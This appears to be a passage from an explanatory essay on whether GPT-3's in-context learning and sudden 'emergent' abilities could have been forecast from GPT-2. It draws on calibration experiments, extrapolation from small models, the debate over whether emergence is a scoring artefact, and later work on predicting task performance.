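Later tests show that Branwen is only partly right to suggest that GPT-2 was too small or too shallow to learn in this way, or had not trained for long enough. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 prompts with up to eight solved examples. They kept the wording of each prompt fixed and averaged the results over different random choices of examples. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of their tasks.

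| Task | No examples | 1 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the departure day in a flight request | 1.0 | 62.3 | 81.1 | 81.8 |
| Find the airline in a flight request | 15.1 | 41.5 | 55.1 | 63.4 |
| Find the director in a question about a film | 29.3 | 26.2 | 70.5 | 77.1 |
| Find the genre in a question about a film | 7.7 | 32.9 | 44.3 | 56.9 |
| Choose the topic of a news article from four | 44.0 | 45.4 | 44.6 | 57.1 |
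| Judge whether a film review is positive | 60.0 | 66.7 | 64.9 | 54.5 |

On the first four tasks, the answer is a piece of the input, and the examples show GPT-2 which piece to copy and where to stop. GPT-2 became very good at this, and with eight examples it found the director about as often as the GPT-3 model with 13 billion parameters, which scored 77.8%. Most of the gain is probably task recognition, because GPT-2 must already have known what a day or a director was. Even so, the gain is large for a prompt to produce in a model from early 2019.

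GPT-2's results on text classification would have given little reason to expect in-context learning from a larger model. Adding examples to the prompt made little difference to GPT-2's score on classifying film reviews and sometimes lowered it. On the same reviews, the full-size GPT-3 scored 71.6% with no examples and 95.6% with eight.

Zhao and colleagues traced much of the trouble to three biases, which they studied mainly in GPT-3. The models favoured answers that appeared often in the prompt, answers near its end, and words that are common in ordinary text. A smaller GPT-3 model classified 88.5% of film reviews correctly when the prompt had a negative example followed by a positive one. With the two examples reversed, it classified 51.3% correctly, which is close to chance.

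Their remedy, contextual calibration, measures this bias and removes it. The researchers put a meaningless input such as "N/A" where the review should go. An unbiased model would give "positive" a probability of 50%, but with one prompt GPT-3 gave it 61.8%. They then divided the model's probability for each answer on a real review by its probability for the same answer on "N/A". If a review gets 60% for positive and 40% for negative, dividing gives 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 for positive and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05 for negative, so the calibrated answer is "negative".

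With this correction, GPT-2's accuracy at sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 categories from one example rose from 33.6% to 69.5%. On film reviews, the correction helped most when GPT-2 was given no examples. Its corrected accuracy was 82.0% with no examples and 64.6% with eight. So the habits that Zhao and colleagues identified had hidden some of GPT-2's skill, but on film reviews that hidden skill was not an ability to learn from examples.

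OpenAI's researchers could have run all of these tests in 2019. Calibration takes only a few lines of code and no labelled data, and the four copying tasks did not need calibration. If the researchers had tried flight requests, they would have seen accuracy rise from 1% to 81% with four examples, a much more striking result than the translation scores they published. With better prompting, they would have found that in-context learning existed and was sometimes useful, but also that it was erratic, and a sceptic could have dismissed it as copying.

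### A line through the small models

To forecast this ability in GPT-3, OpenAI would also have needed to know how the benefit of examples in the prompt changed with model size. OpenAI could have compared GPT-2's four sizes, but the GPT-2 paper does not report such a comparison. The smaller models in the GPT-3 series can stand in for those four, although they had more training text and longer context windows.

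The next table gives the gain from examples in percentage points, calculated from the scores Brown and colleagues published. The forecast extends a straight line through the gains at 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters to 175 billion, with size on a logarithmic scale.

| Test | Gain at 125 million | Gain at 1.3 billion | Forecast for 175 billion | Actual gain at 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
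| Natural Questions | 1.1 | 5.3 | 14.1 | 15.3 |
| TriviaQA | 2.8 | 12.4 | 32.5 | 6.9 |
| LAMBADA | −20.7 | −6.6 | 22.9 | 10.2 |
| HellaSwag | −0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

The line's forecast is surprisingly close on Natural Questions, and on LAMBADA it correctly forecasts a change from a loss to a gain. It is badly wrong on TriviaQA, where the largest model depended less on examples. The average forecast over the four tests is 17.6 points, about twice the actual average of 8.2.

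A researcher with these numbers in 2019 could reasonably have predicted that examples would help a much larger model more than they helped GPT-2, and that the benefit would vary a great deal between tests. Brown and colleagues' hypothesis in the GPT-3 paper was no more specific. But a line through two points is a crude method, and the researcher could have chosen other curves. The method fails completely on three-digit addition, where the small models almost never got an answer right and a straight line through their scores stays near zero.

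### Abilities that appear suddenly

Addition is the leading example in the case against forecasting. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) notes that GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right, while the 13-billion-parameter model got 8% and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. Its co-authors included Tom Brown, Jared Kaplan and several other members of the GPT-3 team, who were by then at Anthropic. Kaplan had warned in 2020, before the GPT-3 results appeared, that a smooth loss curve could hide such changes.

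Ganguli and colleagues found similar jumps outside OpenAI. DeepMind's Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions where guessing gives 25%, while the version with 280 billion scored 60%. They see no contradiction between these jumps and the steady fall in loss. They compare performance on a single task to the weather on one day, and the loss to a seasonal average, which is much easier to predict.

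They also describe an obstacle unrelated to jumps. A language model accepts any input, so an ability can remain unknown until somebody types something that calls for it. GPT-2's skill with flight requests fits this description. The model had the skill from the start, but the published tests didn't measure it, so a forecaster relying on them would have had no scores to extrapolate from.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. For few-shot tasks, this means scores close to guessing up to some size and well above guessing beyond it. They report that in the GPT-3 series, three-digit addition and subtraction emerge at 13 billion parameters, and the four- and five-digit versions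 at 175 billion. Two other abilities they list as emerging at 175 billion are performance on the MMLU benchmark and learning to connect words, such as compass directions, with positions in a grid made of text.

The model size at which an ability "emerges" is partly a matter of judgement. Wei and colleagues count three-digit addition as present at 13 billion parameters, where accuracy is 8%, though that is too low for most practical uses. They also say that better training data could lower the size at which an ability appears.

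Their best example of failed foresight is WiC, a test of word meanings on which GPT-3 did no better than guessing. GPT-3's developers, Brown and colleagues, suspected a flaw in its left-to-right design and proposed training a bidirectional model of similar size. Google then trained PaLM, which also reads from left to right. The version with 62 billion parameters failed the test too, but the one with 540 billion did clearly better than chance, so a larger model of the same kind was enough.

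### Whether the scoring makes the jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), replied that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. An addition is usually right or wrong as a whole. Suppose the answer has four digits, and a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that the whole answer is right is then

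p × p × p × p = p⁴

| Accuracy per digit | Average number of correct digits | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 6% |
| 60% | 2.4 | 13% |
| 70% | 2.8 | 24% |
| 80% | 3.2 | 41% |
| 90% | 3.6 | 66% |

The middle column rises by the same amount at every step, while most of the rise in the last column comes at the end. The effect is stronger with longer answers. At ten digits, the same improvement would raise the share of correct answers from 0.1% to 35%.

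Working backwards from GPT-3's scores to its accuracy per digit makes its jump look gentler. If every three-digit sum had a four-digit answer, and the model got each digit right or wrong independently, a score below 1% would mean that it got fewer than 32% of digits right. Scores of 8% and 80% would correspond to about 53% and 95%. This is only an illustration, because GPT-3 does not write one digit per token and a missed carry can make several digits wrong at once. But a rise from 53% to 95% is not very mysterious for a model thirteen times larger.

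Schaeffer and colleagues also showed, according to Quanta Magazine, that larger models predicted an increasingly correct sequence of digits in addition problems, which made the progress look gradual. They argued that better statistics remove some jumps too. A model that is right once in a thousand attempts will usually score zero on a test of only a hundred questions, and will seem to have no ability at all.

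*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts the argument in a general form. A model of a given size has a continuous score Z on some task, and the test has a pass mark τ. The test reports only

P(Z > τ)

which can rise steeply while Z improves slowly. The book-length theory adds that a test which mixes easy and hard questions can create an apparent threshold as well.

Wei and colleagues had already considered this objection. They measured the loss on the correct answers for six tasks from BIG-Bench, a large test collection, and found that it improved even among small models whose scores were near chance, so the models were making progress that the scores didn't reflect. But they thought all-or-nothing scoring was "at best an incomplete explanation", because similar jumps occur on multiple-choice tests, where answers don't have several parts to get right. The loss on those six tasks also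 didn't indicate the model size at which scores would start to rise.

Multiple choice is still all-or-nothing for each question, so *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) uses continuous measures: the probability that a model gives to the correct option, and the Brier score, which measures how far all of its probabilities are from the right answer. On MMLU and C-Eval, another exam-style test, both measures stayed flat until the model's pre-training loss fell below a certain level, and then improved. Changing the measure did not remove the threshold in these cases. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports sudden changes in continuous measures, although several of these concern vocabulary and word length, which are weak evidence of whether a model can do a task.

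The main difficulty in forecasting with a smoother measure is that someone has to choose it beforehand. In early 2020, a forecaster would have had to think of testing addition, score it by the digit, and guess how accuracy per digit would change over a hundredfold increase in size. After GPT-3, a researcher can try several measures and keep the one that gives a smooth curve. Users also need the whole sum to be right, so a forecast of accuracy per digit still has to be converted into a forecast of correct answers. Near the steep part of the curve, a small error in the first becomes a large error in the second. For a four-digit answer, if the forecast is 80% per digit and the truth is 90%, the predicted score is 41% and the actual score is 66%.

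### One surprise or many

Most of this dispute is about particular skills that researchers test with few-shot prompts rather than in-context learning in general. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, points out that in-context learning can count as an ability nobody explicitly trained for even if it improves gradually. In the GPT-3 paper, the average gain from examples grew fairly steadily with model size.

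In 2023, Sheng Lu and colleagues asked whether emergent abilities are in-context learning itself. If they are, a forecaster would have had to predict only one ability, inferring tasks from a prompt, and could have begun with GPT-2. Predicting each emergent ability separately would have been hopeless, since Wei and colleagues' list contains 137 of them, according to *Emergence* (2025), a review covering physics, biology and computing. *From Approximation to Emergence* takes a similar view of some of these abilities, which it breaks down into memory, knowledge of language and inferring the task from examples.

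Some experimental evidence supports this. According to the 2025 survey, Elhady and colleagues continued pre-training language models in a new language. When the switch was abrupt, in-context learning collapsed almost entirely within 2,000 training steps. The models still learned the new language, but without in-context learning they did not develop the abilities expected to follow.

However, in-context learning cannot explain every jump in performance. GPT-3's arithmetic ability depended more on its size than on examples in the prompt, so it would still have surprised a forecaster who had correctly predicted the model's in-context learning.

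### Forecasts since GPT-3

Researchers now try to predict task scores before they pay for a large training run. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) describes the usual two-stage approach. Researchers first predict the loss from the amount of computation, as OpenAI did for GPT-3, and then fit a second curve from loss to accuracy on a test. In one version, by Chen and colleagues, the second curve is fitted only to models in which the ability has already emerged, so it could not have predicted three-digit addition from models that could not add.

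In the best-known forecast of this kind, made in 2023, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from runs with as little as a thousandth of the computation. It extrapolated the average logarithm of the pass rate, a much smoother measure than the number of problems solved, but noted that performance on individual problems sometimes got worse as models grew. Smaller models also already had the skill to some degree, since otherwise there would have been no pass rates to fit.

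Results from small models still don't reliably predict how larger models will perform on a single task. For example, *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025) reports that small models' scores on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, are very noisy, and that those of the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, even trend in the wrong direction. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) covers models from 153 million to 1.5 billion parameters, almost exactly the range of GPT-2, and finds that their accuracy on tasks varies far more than their loss. Averages over several tasks are steadier, as are measures based on the probability of the right answer. Someone extrapolating from GPT-2 in 2019 would have faced the same noise and done best to forecast an average over several tasks.

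*Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) comes closest to the forecast OpenAI lacked. It models task performance as a function of both training compute and the context the model receives, and reports accurate predictions for versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The larger of these models is less than twice the size of the smaller, whereas GPT-3 was more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2.

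*Capability Salience Vector* (2025) still calls it uncertain whether scaling laws can directly predict accuracy on a task. The fairest test would fix the tasks, the number of examples and the scoring before anyone trained the larger model, and include tasks that the small models fail. No published study seems to have done this for in-context learning, so how often such forecasts succeed on tasks chosen in advance is unknown.
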